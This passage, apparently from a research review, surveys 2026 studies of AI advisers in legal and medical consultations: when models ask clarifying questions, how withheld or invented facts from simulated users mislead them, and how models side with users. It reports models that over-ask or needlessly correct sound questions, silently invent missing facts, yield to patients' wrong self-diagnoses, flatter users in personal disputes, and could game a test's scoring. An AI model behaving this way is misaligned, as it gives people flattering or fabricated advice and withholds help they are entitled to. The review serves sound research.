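Developers can also train a model to ask. In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) built a test called AskBench by removing details from exam questions or adding confident false claims to them. Each altered question has a list of points the model must ask about or correct, and a simulated user reveals only what the model asks for. The researchers used similar lists to train a model with seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The table shows the rewards for the version trained on missing details.

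| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answered before the last turn | −2 |
| Asked about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Asked about some of the points | +0.8 |
| Asked about every point | +1 |
| Gave a correct final answer | +1 |
| Gave a wrong final answer | −1 |
| Was still asking on the last turn | −2 |

On questions with missing details, accuracy rose from 33.2 to 61.5 per cent. The model resolved every missing point before giving its final answer 67.9 per cent of the time, up from 21.4 per cent. Two much larger but now old models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, did so only about 12 per cent of the time. They still answered 56.7 and 49.5 per cent of the questions correctly, because they often guessed the missing details well enough.

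The training also made the model ask when it didn't need to. On a separate set of tasks, the share of clear requests that it answered directly fell from 100 to 62.5 per cent. All the reported shares are multiples of one-eighth, so the set may have included very few clear requests, but the rewards make such a drop likely. In training, something was always missing, so the model had little chance to learn when a direct answer was right.

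Steenhuis and Harvey (2026), in *On Wednesdays, We Ask Questions*, studied questions with a narrower purpose. Their system, FETCH, sorts people who need legal help into categories so that a bar association can refer them to a suitable lawyer. To test it, they wrote 200 scenarios in which one hidden fact should change the category. For example, someone who hurt her knee has a personal injury case, but if she hurt it while stocking shelves at work, she has a workers' compensation case.

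Cheap models sorted cases well but wrote poor questions, and better instructions alone didn't fix this. When the larger GPT-5 wrote the questions, the answers made the sorting more accurate. But the system didn't draw out facts consistently, including facts about domestic violence. In one scenario, a user asks how to separate from a partner after disagreements and doesn't mention that the partner has cut off her access to their bank account. Steenhuis and Harvey suggest adding fixed sets of screening questions in some areas of law. Such questions would help the Californian tenant who left because of violence, since a system that picks questions by what usually matters in deposit disputes might never ask why she left.

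### Do models ask?

Without special training or instructions, models seldom ask for clarification. Su and Cardie found that their models often recognised ambiguous questions but almost always answered them anyway. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made their answers more accurate but made them even less likely to ask. If a tenant uploads her tenancy agreement, an assistant might therefore give a better-informed answer but be less likely to ask about her rent.

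Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards answers people rate as useful, so models learn not to show their doubts. The models they tested are old, but *InsufficiencyBench* found related problems in ten frontier models in 2026. Practising attorneys annotated 58 American legal questions and 144 versions with important facts missing. The median model identified 44 per cent of the missing facts. Some models hedged everything, and others silently invented the facts they needed. No model both spotted the gaps in incomplete questions and answered complete ones directly.

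Asking late can also lead to worse advice. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) starts from a finding by Laban and colleagues that fifteen leading models performed 39 per cent worse on average when they received the same information over several turns instead of all at once. The models tended to answer early, fill the gaps with guesses and then stick to those guesses. A tenant who mentions her rent arrears in her third message may still get advice based on an earlier guess that she had none.

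Chen and colleagues reduced this problem in models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They first trained the models on conversations that wait or ask while facts are missing, which made them wait too often. They then trained each model, given a problem in pieces, to match the final answer of a copy given the whole problem at once. On school maths problems given in pieces, the trained models performed 92 to 100 per cent as well as the original models did with all the facts in one message. A simulated user eventually supplied every fact in these problems, which a tenant may not do.

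### What asking adds in 432 legal cases

Zhang and colleagues, who also used an experiment with student writers to show how often laypeople omit important facts, ran the fullest test of whether asking improves advice. For their LexPilot benchmark, they wrote two consultations for each of 432 Chinese civil judgments. One contained the facts needed to predict the court's decision, and the other lacked facts central to the dispute. Legal experts checked both versions.

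In a pilot study with the students' incomplete texts, GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 flagged the information as inadequate in only 4.2 to 7.3 per cent of cases and predicted the verdict outright in 34.4 to 41.3 per cent. For the main test, the researchers told ten models to answer if the facts were sufficient and otherwise to ask one question at a time. With this instruction, the main error changed from answering too soon to asking too much. Claude Opus 5 was the best at telling complete consultations from incomplete ones, with a score of 0.72 out of 1. It correctly identified 84 per cent of the incomplete consultations but only 61 per cent of the complete ones.

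When the researchers required a question, Claude Opus 5 again did best, asking at least one useful question within two rounds in 74 per cent of cases. Models did worst on disputes about amounts of money and relatively badly on a group of cases that included leases, and the tenant's problem falls into both categories. In the group that included leases, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 69 per cent of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 61 per cent.

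The models then predicted whether the court had supported, partly supported or dismissed each claim. The scores below measure agreement with the court, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Mistaking a supported claim for a dismissed one lowers the score more than being off by one category.

| Model | No questions | Off-target questions | Its own questions | Targeted questions | All the facts |
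|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.386 | 0.518 | 0.557 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.428 | 0.373 | 0.479 | 0.532 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.357 | 0.303 | 0.428 | 0.488 | 0.592 |

Claude Opus 5 closed about 40 per cent of the gap between the incomplete and complete consultations by asking its own questions. Asking helped eight of the ten models and slightly hurt the other two. On average, the models still scored 23.84 per cent lower than when they had all the facts, even though the simulated users were cooperative. The three models in the table scored lower when users were less forthcoming.

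For the off-target and targeted columns, the researchers gave each model the key facts and told it to write questions that would either miss them or draw them out, so these columns show the effect of bad and good questions, not how often models ask them. Every model did worse after three rounds of off-target questions than after none. Perhaps the extra detail made the accounts seem complete, or distracted the models from what mattered. Either way, a poor question can worsen the answer as well as waste the user's time.

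Even when targeted questions recovered every missing fact, the models scored about 0.09 to 0.10 lower than they did on the complete consultations. Zhang and colleagues suggest that differences in how the dialogues presented the information may explain part of the gap. The result also fits the finding that models use facts less well when the facts arrive in pieces.

### Wording the question

The instruction in that test required the model to name one missing point, explain why it mattered to the court's decision, and ask one clear question about it. Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid aggressive questioning and get clearer replies, but they didn't compare this format with others.

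Asking one question at a time also lets the assistant skip questions that earlier answers make unnecessary. If the tenant says she owes more than her deposit, the assistant needn't ask about the carpets. But every extra turn is another chance for her to leave. Zhao and colleagues instead give a model the highest reward for covering every missing point in one message. Unlike a real tenant, a simulated user won't overlook one of several questions.

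Giving a reason can make the purpose of a question clear. Steenhuis and Harvey cite research on court websites in which people were unsure why they were being asked something, particularly when the subject was sensitive. But a reason can also reveal which answer is favourable, as when the assistant tells the tenant that arrears would defeat her claim before asking about them. The table shows how this affects the value of the question, using the shares of false answers assumed earlier.

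| Assumption about the answers | Value of asking about arrears |
|---|---|
| Every answer is true | £102 |
| A quarter of those who owe rent deny it | £74 |
| Three-quarters deny it, having heard what is at stake | £23 |
| Four-fifths deny it, mostly by honest mistake | £18 |

This drawback can't show up with a truthful simulated user, so the legal test provides little evidence on whether explaining the stakes is wise. The assistant could give a reason for asking that doesn't favour a particular answer, such as "I need this to work out how much you could claim." It should also avoid leading questions, for the same reason doctors do.

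For the tenant in the last row of the table, who left without proper notice, the assistant should ask a different question. She can probably say when she gave notice and which month her last payment covered, and the assistant can work out the debt from those dates.

The bar association staff who tried FETCH also disliked legal jargon, duplicate questions and questions the user had already answered. Steenhuis and Harvey revised the model's instructions, telling it to write "court order to stay away" instead of "restraining order" and not to ask whether a problem concerns a deposit when the user has just said her landlord won't return one.

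### Guessing, asking too much, and doing both at once

Asking too much and asking too little rarely do equal harm. In the tenant's case, a question is worth £74 if her account lacks the fact. It costs about £14, assuming it takes £2 of her time and carries a 2 per cent chance that she gives up. The assistant should ask whenever the chance that it lacks the answer is above about 19 per cent. On these figures, asking the tenant for something she has already said costs less than failing to ask for something she left out.

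The case for asking is weaker when less is at stake or users are quick to leave. Steenhuis and Harvey warn that irrelevant or confusing questions may make people give up before they get a referral. Instructions to be more careful can also make a model object to sound questions. In a pilot described in *It noticed your question couldn't be answered. Then it answered* (2026), researchers told a small Llama model to check the assumptions in users' questions. The model challenged 74 per cent of the false assumptions but also found fault with 57 per cent of the sound questions.

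An assistant can sometimes act first and let the user correct it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an assistant that compares the value of asking with the value of acting now and possibly being corrected. On household tasks it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained to ask, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. When simulated users could easily correct an answer, asking first often added nothing. Ordinary reasoning models did not show this judgement, and they asked for less clarification as their reasoning effort increased.

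Users can correct an assistant's mistakes when they can recognise them. Someone who wanted blue plates will notice if they get white ones, but a tenant who doesn't know that it matters whether her rent is paid can't correct an assistant that has wrongly assumed it is. She may learn of the mistake from her landlord, after she has spent £150.

A provisional reply is safer if it begins with steps that make sense whatever the answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) points out that an agent can keep working while it waits for a reply, and an adviser can do the same:

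> I'd hold off on accepting or refusing the £500 for now, and I'd ask the landlord for an itemised list of deductions. Which month did your last rent payment cover? I need to know that to work out what a claim would be worth.

Even if the tenant never replies, she has a useful next step. The message doesn't tell her which answer would help her case, and it doesn't commit the assistant to a guess it may later find hard to drop. If the offer expires that evening, the assistant should add the conditional advice immediately, because she may have to decide before it can reply again.

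In an emergency, such as a sudden, very severe headache, the assistant should tell the user to get help before it asks anything.

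## How badly do hidden and invented symptoms mislead current models?

Asking a question helps only if the user answers truthfully. She may still withhold the fact or make something up. In 2026, several research teams measured how much this harms medical diagnosis, mostly using language models to play the patients.

Luo and colleagues, who distinguished information deficit from information pollution, ran the most detailed of these tests. They kept 85 of 107 practice cases from medical training, choosing those that at least one of their five models could diagnose through conversation alone. Claude Opus 4.5 played the patient, using a list of 8 to 16 facts and a script for how to behave. The model playing the doctor could ask questions for up to 20 turns before it had to name a diagnosis.

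Each model was tested on every case 17 times, for a total of 7,225 conversations. The patient cooperated in one of the 17, was difficult in one way in ten, and was difficult in two ways in six. Difficult patients rambled, were impatient, held facts back or invented symptoms. The table shows how often each model was right and the average number of turns it took with a cooperative patient.

| Model | Turns | Cooperative | Withholding | Inventing | Both |
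|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.9 | 90.6% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 52.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 82.4% | 74.1% | 63.5% | 47.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.4 | 77.6% | 68.2% | 55.3% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 18.2 | 74.1% | 62.4% | 54.1% | 38.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 12.3 | 69.4% | 63.5% | 49.4% | 32.9% |

Withholding lowered accuracy by 9.9 percentage points on average, and inventing symptoms lowered it by 22.4. Inventing was the only single behaviour whose effect was too large to be explained by chance in all five models. Milder behaviour did much less harm. Accuracy fell by 2.8 points when patients were merely reluctant and by 3.1 when they occasionally contradicted themselves. Rambling did no measurable harm, perhaps because patients who rambled revealed slightly more facts.

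Invented symptoms misled the models even though the patient also disclosed most of the true facts. The share of true facts disclosed fell by only 6 percentage points when the patient invented symptoms, compared with about 8 when the patient withheld facts, so most of the extra errors must come from the false facts.

These results don't show that inventing is always twice as harmful as withholding, because there is no common unit for how much a patient hides or invents. One script had the patient hide 9 of 15 facts, and withholding might have been the more harmful of the two if the patient had hidden more or invented less. Patients probably withhold facts far more often than they invent them. On these figures, withholding would cause more wrong diagnoses overall if it were more than about 2.3 times as common as inventing.

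A false "no" also did less harm than an invented story. The models scored 10.3 points lower when patients denied things that were true, about the same drop as when patients withheld information. Luo and colleagues suggest that a denial mostly removes information, while an invented story supplies a rival explanation. A tenant who falsely writes that she owed no rent is more like the patient who denies a symptom. But other facts in a diagnosis can make up for a false one, while her claim may depend entirely on whether she owed rent.

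### Does it help to ask more questions?

Luo and colleagues conclude that thorough questioning recovers withheld facts but can't compensate for false ones. The first claim has some support. When patients both withheld facts and tried to dominate the conversation, the share of facts revealed fell by 12 to 14 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek, which took the most turns, and by 16 to 18 points for Claude and Gemini, which took the fewest.

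The accuracy figures are less consistent. When patients only withheld facts, DeepSeek lost more accuracy than Claude, although it normally took about twice as many turns. When patients invented symptoms, the two thorough models lost 19 and 20 points while the two quick ones lost 22 and 31, so thoroughness may have helped a little there too. But the five models differ in many other ways, so these results can't establish whether thoroughness makes a difference.

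The result for withheld facts also depends on how the simulated patient behaves. In the one withholding script that Luo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient reveals a hidden fact once the doctor asks directly, explains why it matters and offers reassurance. If the other scripts are similar, the result partly reflects an assumption that good questions get patients to disclose withheld facts.

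### A patient who hides and invents

The vertigo case shows how the two behaviours can reinforce each other. The patient is a 59-year-old man with harmless vertigo that lasts about three minutes and starts when he turns his head. When he only withheld facts, he didn't mention the short duration or the trigger until the doctor asked. When he only made false statements, he first claimed that the spell had lasted 10 to 15 minutes, then later agreed that it was closer to three. All five models diagnosed him correctly in both versions.

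When he did both, four of the five diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply. He still exaggerated the duration, but now he withheld the true one, so nothing corrected the mistake. The longer spell fitted the wrong diagnosis, and he had hidden the trigger that would have ruled it out. Luo and colleagues also say he invented slurred speech and blurred vision, but neither appears in the script they print, so it is unclear which false details contributed most to the wrong diagnosis.

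Qwen was the exception. It asked whether the spell had begun just after the simulated patient moved his head, for example by rolling over in bed, and he said it had. Qwen then carried out a head-movement test, and he reported that the vertigo came back. A chatbot couldn't perform that test on a real patient, so Qwen's success depended partly on a physical check that the evaluation was meant to exclude.

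Each model had only one conversation per case and behaviour, so chance may have affected the result in any single case, but the averages show the same pattern. If withholding and inventing symptoms reduced accuracy independently, the models should have been right about 49 per cent of the time when patients did both, but they were right only 40 per cent of the time. Withholding combined with denial reduced accuracy no more than their separate effects predicted.

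In another case, the patient had neuroleptic malignant syndrome, a dangerous reaction to antipsychotic drugs that causes fever, stiffness and confusion. The patient also invented a pounding headache and a sore neck. Together with the fever, these symptoms suggest meningitis, which four of the five models diagnosed. Claude asked a routine question about medicines, learned that the patient was taking the antipsychotic haloperidol, and got the diagnosis right. Gemini and GPT-5.4 never asked about medicines.

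The invented story included nothing about medicines, so the question about them got a true answer. A doctor's routine list of questions can likewise draw out facts that a false story doesn't cover, but models don't reliably follow such a list. In *AIPatient Arena* (2026), which used simulated patients built from health records, models scored at least 4.43 out of 5 for interviewing skills but repeatedly left out the patient's past medical history.

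### Fears, misconceptions and money worries

Giving the same model more turns is a better test of longer questioning. *MedConceal* (Han, Chan and colleagues, 2026) did this with 300 cases based on conversations from a Reddit forum where doctors answer the public's questions. Each simulated patient had hidden concerns, such as a fear, a misconception about treatment, difficulty understanding the doctor or a worry about money.

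The patient program scores each of the doctor's messages, for example on whether it responds to the patient's feelings, invites the patient to share worries or touches on the hidden concern. It keeps a running average of these scores and reveals the concern once the average is high enough. To stop models from gaming the test, it gives no credit for a question that merely uses the test's own category names.

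Han and colleagues compared five models with 159 human clinicians, most of whom had five years' experience or less, on two tasks. The first task was to draw out the patient's concerns and then list them. In the second, the doctor had to deal with the patient's main concern and guide the patient towards a particular plan. The clinicians' conversations averaged about eight turns. The models had eight turns in one version and up to 20 in the other, though they could stop earlier in the first task.

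| Doctor | Concerns revealed, short | Concerns revealed, long | Matched but not revealed, short | Main concern addressed, short | Main concern addressed, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human clinicians | 55.8% | – | 22.7% | 42.7% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.2% | 54.2% | 27.0% | 29.3% | 33.3% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 52.0% | 94.4% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 43.1% | 93.4% | 5.7% | 3.0% | 7.3% |
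| Doctor-R1 | 34.8% | 76.2% | 39.7% | 15.0% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.7% | 25.2% | 54.0% | 7.7% | 12.6% |

The clinicians drew out slightly more concerns than the best model in conversations of similar length. Longer conversations helped three of the models greatly and the other two hardly at all. But a model can draw out a concern without recognising it. Qwen correctly listed only 6 per cent of the hidden concerns after its long conversations, although the patients had revealed 93 per cent of them. The clinicians correctly listed 41 per cent.

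A doctor can also list the right concern without getting the patient to reveal it. Han and colleagues call this "matched but not revealed", and count the cases in which the doctor listed at least one real concern although the simulator had recorded none as revealed. GPT-5.2 did this in more than half of its short conversations. It probably guessed well. For example, a doctor might assume that a patient who keeps putting off a scan is afraid of the result.

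Even a correct guess of this kind can be a poor basis for advice, because the doctor would have made the same guess about a patient who was putting off the scan for lack of money. But some of these matches may not have been pure guesses. The model that judged the lists was told to accept a match only if the patient's own words supported it, so the patient may have given hints that the simulator didn't count as revealing anything.

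The clinicians did better on the second task, addressing the main concern in 42.7 per cent of cases compared with 29.3 per cent for Claude, the best model in short conversations. Doctor-R1, a model trained for medical interviews, matched the clinicians when it had 20 turns, but often succeeded with different patients. Both succeeded in 63 cases, only the clinician in 65 and only Doctor-R1 in another 65.

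In the cases where only the clinician succeeded, Doctor-R1 used 89 per cent of its turns to reassure the patient or give instructions and less than 1 per cent to ask about concerns. One patient with a knee injury lived on a remote island. The clinician found out that cost and travel were obstacles and suggested a remote consultation. Doctor-R1 recommended seeing an orthopaedic specialist from the start, and the obstacles never came up. Yet across the task, 76 per cent of its turns showed at least moderate empathy, compared with 23 per cent of the clinicians' turns.

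The rankings in this test are more informative than the percentages, which depend on how the test is set up. When Han and colleagues made the patients slightly more guarded, Doctor-R1's success rate in short conversations fell from 15 per cent to 2.3 per cent. The second task also accepts only one plan per patient, so a doctor who found a sensible alternative could fail.

### Contradictions and self-diagnoses

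Some false statements can be detected because they contradict something else the speaker said. In one consultation, a parent said that she had given her baby a little millet porridge, then added that she hadn't introduced any new foods. A doctor can tell without an outside source that one of these statements is wrong, but has to ask which one.

Li, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Idealized Patients*, collected 692 dialogues from real and role-played consultations in English and Chinese, each containing an awkward statement, such as a contradiction or a self-diagnosis. They gave 11 models each dialogue up to and including that statement, then examined the next reply. Across all models, about 10 per cent of replies to a contradiction relied on it without resolving it, and about 1 per cent of replies to a self-diagnosis accepted it without checking. GPT-5 mishandled 2 of the 91 contradictions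 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mishandled 7.

These rates are low, but the models seldom recovered from a failure. When Li and colleagues continued all 189 failed conversations with a simulated patient, the models corrected only four of the mistakes. An early error about the facts can therefore persist even when the model can ask more questions.

Li and colleagues also inserted 50 abnormal measurements into dialogues. They modelled the measurements on a patient who said his blood sugar was under control at "eight hundred", a dangerously high level. GPT-4 failed to challenge 31 of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 9, and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 2. Medical knowledge is enough to catch an error like this, but not a false statement that is plausible, such as a report of vertigo lasting ten minutes.

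Telling the models to watch for such problems reduced failures but also led them to correct patients who had said nothing wrong. When the instruction named the four kinds of failure, Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures fell from 14 to 5, but its needless corrections rose from 0 to 23 across 352 ordinary dialogues. GPT-4o did this scoring and agreed with human reviewers only 78 per cent of the time, but needless corrections rose for every model.

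In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including the newer Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with a simulated patient who described a case in full, then insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without adding any symptoms. When that diagnosis was a close alternative to the right one, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7 per cent of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7 per cent. The average for all nine models was 32.1 per cent.

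The newer models resisted absurd suggestions much better. Claude Sonnet 5 never adopted an invented disease, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 2.8 per cent of conversations, compared with half for the older Gemma 3. But models often abandoned their first diagnosis for a third one that neither side had proposed. When the suggestion was a close alternative, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5 per cent of conversations, and on exam-style cases both newer models lost about 12 points of accuracy.

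Even when the patient didn't name a disease, mild disagreement alone changed the leading diagnosis in 65 per cent of conversations, averaged over the nine models. Manoranjan and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning, which might have changed the results. They also kept the symptoms fixed, so they tested how newer models respond to pressure, not how the models cope with hidden or invented symptoms.

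### Training with patients who answer only what they are asked

Developers can train models to look for hidden facts. In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on about 57,000 simulated patients. About 5,000 had a decisive fact they revealed only when asked a specific question, and about 2,600 others were difficult in ways that put safety at risk, such as playing down an emergency.

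One patient, Wendi, has swollen lips. Two weeks ago she started taking lisinopril, a blood pressure drug that can cause this swelling. If the doctor asks about medicines, she says only that she takes "a blood pressure pill", and she gives the name only if the doctor asks for it. She reveals nothing when asked "Anything else I should know?" In the conversation that Liévin and colleagues print, the model asks for the drug's exact name and how long she has been taking it, and makes the right diagnosis.

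During training, the model attempts each consultation several times. A second model scores each attempt on the diagnosis, the treatment plan, the questions asked and other qualities, and training makes the choices in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. A penalty for conversations over 30 turns discourages the model from asking about everything. The typical conversation still grew from about 18 turns to 23.

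On 200 new cases with difficult patients, the trained model made a good diagnosis 88 per cent of the time, up from 81 per cent. It still missed a critical question in 43.5 per cent of cases, down from 65.5 per cent. The test cases and scoring came from the same system as the training, so some of the gain may not carry over to other settings.

Other evidence is mixed, and none of it involves real patients. On AgentClinic and CRAFT-MD, two outside tests of diagnosis through conversation, the trained model's gains ranged from 1.6 to 6.5 points and could have been due to chance. But when doctors compared 97 pairs of consultations without knowing which model was which, they preferred the trained model's information gathering in 91 per cent of them.

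The training sometimes helped with false claims as well. One simulated patient demanded abdominal surgery for a self-diagnosed fistula, an abnormal passage between organs. The original model accepted the diagnosis, but the trained model kept asking questions until the patient admitted that there was no fistula. Questions can draw out such an admission only if the patient knows that the claim is false.

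### When questions aren't enough

An AI adviser should ask when a fact is missing and look for an outside check when a stated fact may be false. Tests with simulated patients give only limited support for asking, because their designers decide which questions get the patient to reveal a fact. They give less direct support for outside checks. Luo and colleagues recommend checking against examinations, laboratory results or health records, but their test didn't include any of these, so it shows how badly false symptoms mislead models but not how much checking would help.

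Simulations aren't the only reason for a check. If a tenant who owes rent has denied it and would do so again, the assistant learns nothing by asking her a second time. In the earlier invented example, 505 tenants denied owing rent and 35 of them, or 7 per cent, did owe it. Suppose the assistant asks to see the landlord's list of deductions, and that landlords list unpaid rent for 95 per cent of the tenants who owe it and 5 per cent of those who don't.

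The chance that the tenant owes rent rises from 7 per cent to about 59 per cent if the list mentions unpaid rent, and falls to about 0.4 per cent if it doesn't. About four in ten tenants whose landlords list unpaid rent would owe nothing, so the assistant should check the list against the tenant's payment records before accepting the landlord's figure.

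## What happens when the assistant hears one side of a dispute?

The landlord's list of deductions is useful partly because it comes from the other side. In a dispute, someone outside the conversation has their own account of what happened. The landlord has the rent ledger, photographs from the day the tenant left and perhaps a cleaner's invoice. The tenant may never have seen some of these and may prefer not to mention others.

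Her account also mixes what happened with her interpretation of it. Suppose she writes that her landlord is stealing her £1,200 deposit to punish her for complaining about the damp. She knows that she complained and that he hasn't returned the money. She is guessing at his motive, and "stealing" is a legal conclusion that depends on whether he has a right to the money. An assistant that treats her whole sentence as fact accepts the guess and the legal conclusion too, even if she has told it everything she knows.

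### From a client's belief to a confident memo

*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026; a different team from LexPilot's) tested whether models can tell a client's beliefs from the facts. Twenty-five legal experts wrote two versions of the facts in each of 461 published court decisions, 264 under Chinese law and 197 under American law. One version gives what the client believes, in everyday language, and the other gives what the court found. Each case has 12 pairs of belief and finding on average, and in more than two-thirds of the pairs, the court corrected, narrowed or rejected the client's belief.

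A language model plays the client and knows only the client's version of events. The model being tested plays the lawyer and can ask questions for up to ten turns before it writes a memo on the case. A panel of models then scores the questions and the memo using the court's version. The panel excludes models made by the same company as the one being tested. Legal experts checked 422 of the panel's decisions and agreed with 95.5 per cent of them.

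One client, Huang, was injured at a factory and signed a settlement for 4,000 yuan on leaving hospital. Huang believes the settlement is invalid because the factory applied pressure. The appeal court rejected that argument but revoked the settlement as grossly unfair, because Huang had signed before anyone assessed the disability, for far less than the law provides, and without knowing that the employer had applied for official recognition of the injury the day before. Olmo 3 32B, one of the weaker models, followed Huang's theory in its memo and misstated the payment as 40,000 yuan.

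GPT-5.5 had the best legal reasoning of the 26 models. The table compares it with four others, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Facts collected | Necessary questions asked | Legal reasoning | Claims supported by the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.837 | 0.576 | 0.562 | 0.934 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.732 | 0.399 | 0.472 | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.730 | 0.355 | 0.440 | 0.873 |
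| GLM-5.1 | 0.766 | 0.360 | 0.418 | 0.884 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.805 | 0.386 | 0.349 | 0.741 |

The legal reasoning score is the average of two others, one for whether the memo treats each fact correctly in light of the court's findings and one for whether it addresses the legal points the experts thought necessary. Grok collected almost as many facts as GPT-5.5 but reasoned much less well from them, so getting the client to talk is not enough to ensure good legal reasoning.

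In a dispute about performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 collected 95 per cent of the facts, and the conversation supported every claim in its memo. A developer who checked the memo only for invented facts would have found nothing wrong. The memo still scored only 0.1 for its treatment of the facts and 0 for the legal points. The client thought the employer had underpaid wages, and Claude adopted that theory. It should first have tested whether a contract or policy promised the bonus, whether an entry on the pay slip amounted to a promise, and whether a later, affiliated company was a separate employer.

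Kimi K2.6 went further in a case about an online report and a photograph. Its client gave short, evasive answers about whether the photograph was masked, what identifying details had appeared and where the report came from. Despite these gaps, the model presented the claim as strong in its memo, treating the report as fabricated, the photograph as identifiable and the parents' right to sue as straightforward. It had collected 82 per cent of the facts but scored 0 on both parts of legal reasoning.

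The client in that case was playing one of four styles: cooperative, dependent (deferring to the lawyer), withdrawn or adversarial. Every client appears once in each style, with the same underlying beliefs. Models did worse with dependent and withdrawn clients than with cooperative ones, while adversarial clients lowered performance much less. A client who argues probably gives the lawyer more information. A tenant who writes "you know best, just tell me what to send him" may therefore get worse advice than one who disputes every point, though she needs the help more.

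Asking more questions won't correct a one-sided account if they are all meant to support it. Zhang, Shi and colleagues describe a model that asked for documents to prove that a client's job had not changed, when it should have checked whether it had. Asking a tenant "Do you have photographs showing that the flat was clean?" has the same fault, because it seeks evidence for her case. "What did the landlord's check-out report say?" could reveal a weakness in it.

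The reasoning scores measure more than how readily models believe clients, because some cases depend on contested law. In one, a mother argued that the police had violated her constitutional rights by failing to enforce a restraining order. A federal appeals court found that the town's policy had denied her due process, but the Supreme Court decided that she had no protected right to enforcement. A model that agreed with her would lose marks for a view that federal judges had shared. Supreme Court cases make up the largest share of the American set, so this problem may be fairly common there. The pay dispute is better evidence of misplaced trust, because the model didn't ask what the claim was based on.

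### Siding with the person who asks

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its users too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied it in personal conflicts. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time.

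Reddit's readers had also heard only one side, yet they found enough in the poster's own words to reach the opposite verdict. The lack of a second account therefore can't explain why the models were more lenient. In one of the study's examples, reprinted by The Decoder, someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply praised the person's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

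The 51 per cent figure needs some care. The human rate of siding with the author is zero only because of how the researchers picked the posts. They also told the models to give only a verdict, so the models couldn't ask questions or answer conditionally. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to test how such replies affect users. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum in which readers had blamed the poster, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers had instructed it to treat the user's actions as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified. The table shows how people who received approval differed from those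 who received disapproval.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with warm or neutral wording | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Their own conflict, in a live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

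Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received disapproving replies, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received approving ones. Yet participants rated the approving replies as better, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. They often described it as "objective" or "fair", and a user who thinks an opinion is neutral has little reason to seek another.

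The approving model may have had this effect partly because it rarely mentioned the other person's perspective. In the preprint of the same study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that it did so in fewer than 10 per cent of its replies in the live chats. The disapproving model mentioned that perspective much more often.

These experiments compare two extremes, and neither version of the chatbot was told to weigh the facts. They can't show how much of the difference arose because flattery made people surer of themselves and how much because criticism made them less sure. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, so some people who saw no need to apologise may have been right. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral reply because people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. If an assistant helps the tenant write an angry letter without comment, she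 may therefore take its help as agreement.

### How the judgement moves as the story comes out

People seldom tell the whole story in one message. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) split each of 100 posts from the same kind of forum into pieces and revealed them in order. After successive pieces, they measured the probability a model gave to the poster being at fault. In one version the model only read the pieces, and in the other it replied as an adviser to a simulated user who told the story in conversation.

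The simulated user told each story in three ways with the same facts: neutrally, with added self-blame, and with added grievances and justifications. A perfect judge would reach the same verdict each time. The seven models tested were all openly available and fairly old. Their average accuracy at the end didn't differ significantly between the three styles, so the narrator's excuses seem to have had little effect on the verdict.

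Being in a conversation affected the models' judgments more than the excuses did. Models judged the author less likely to be at fault when advising the author than when only reading the same events. The gap was widest before most of the damaging facts had come out. The larger models narrowed it as those facts arrived, while the smaller ones tended to keep favouring the author.

This bias made the models' final judgements worse when the author was at fault and better when the author wasn't, so overall accuracy hardly changed for most models. It would still be a problem for an assistant that advises both sides. Suppose 100 tenants and their 100 landlords all consult it, and one side wins each dispute. If its overall confidence is calibrated, its average figures for the tenants and the landlords must add up to 100 per cent. If it gives the tenants 75 per cent and the landlords 65, the total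 is 40 points too high. Its confidence on the stated facts could correctly add up to more than 100 per cent, because each side states different facts.

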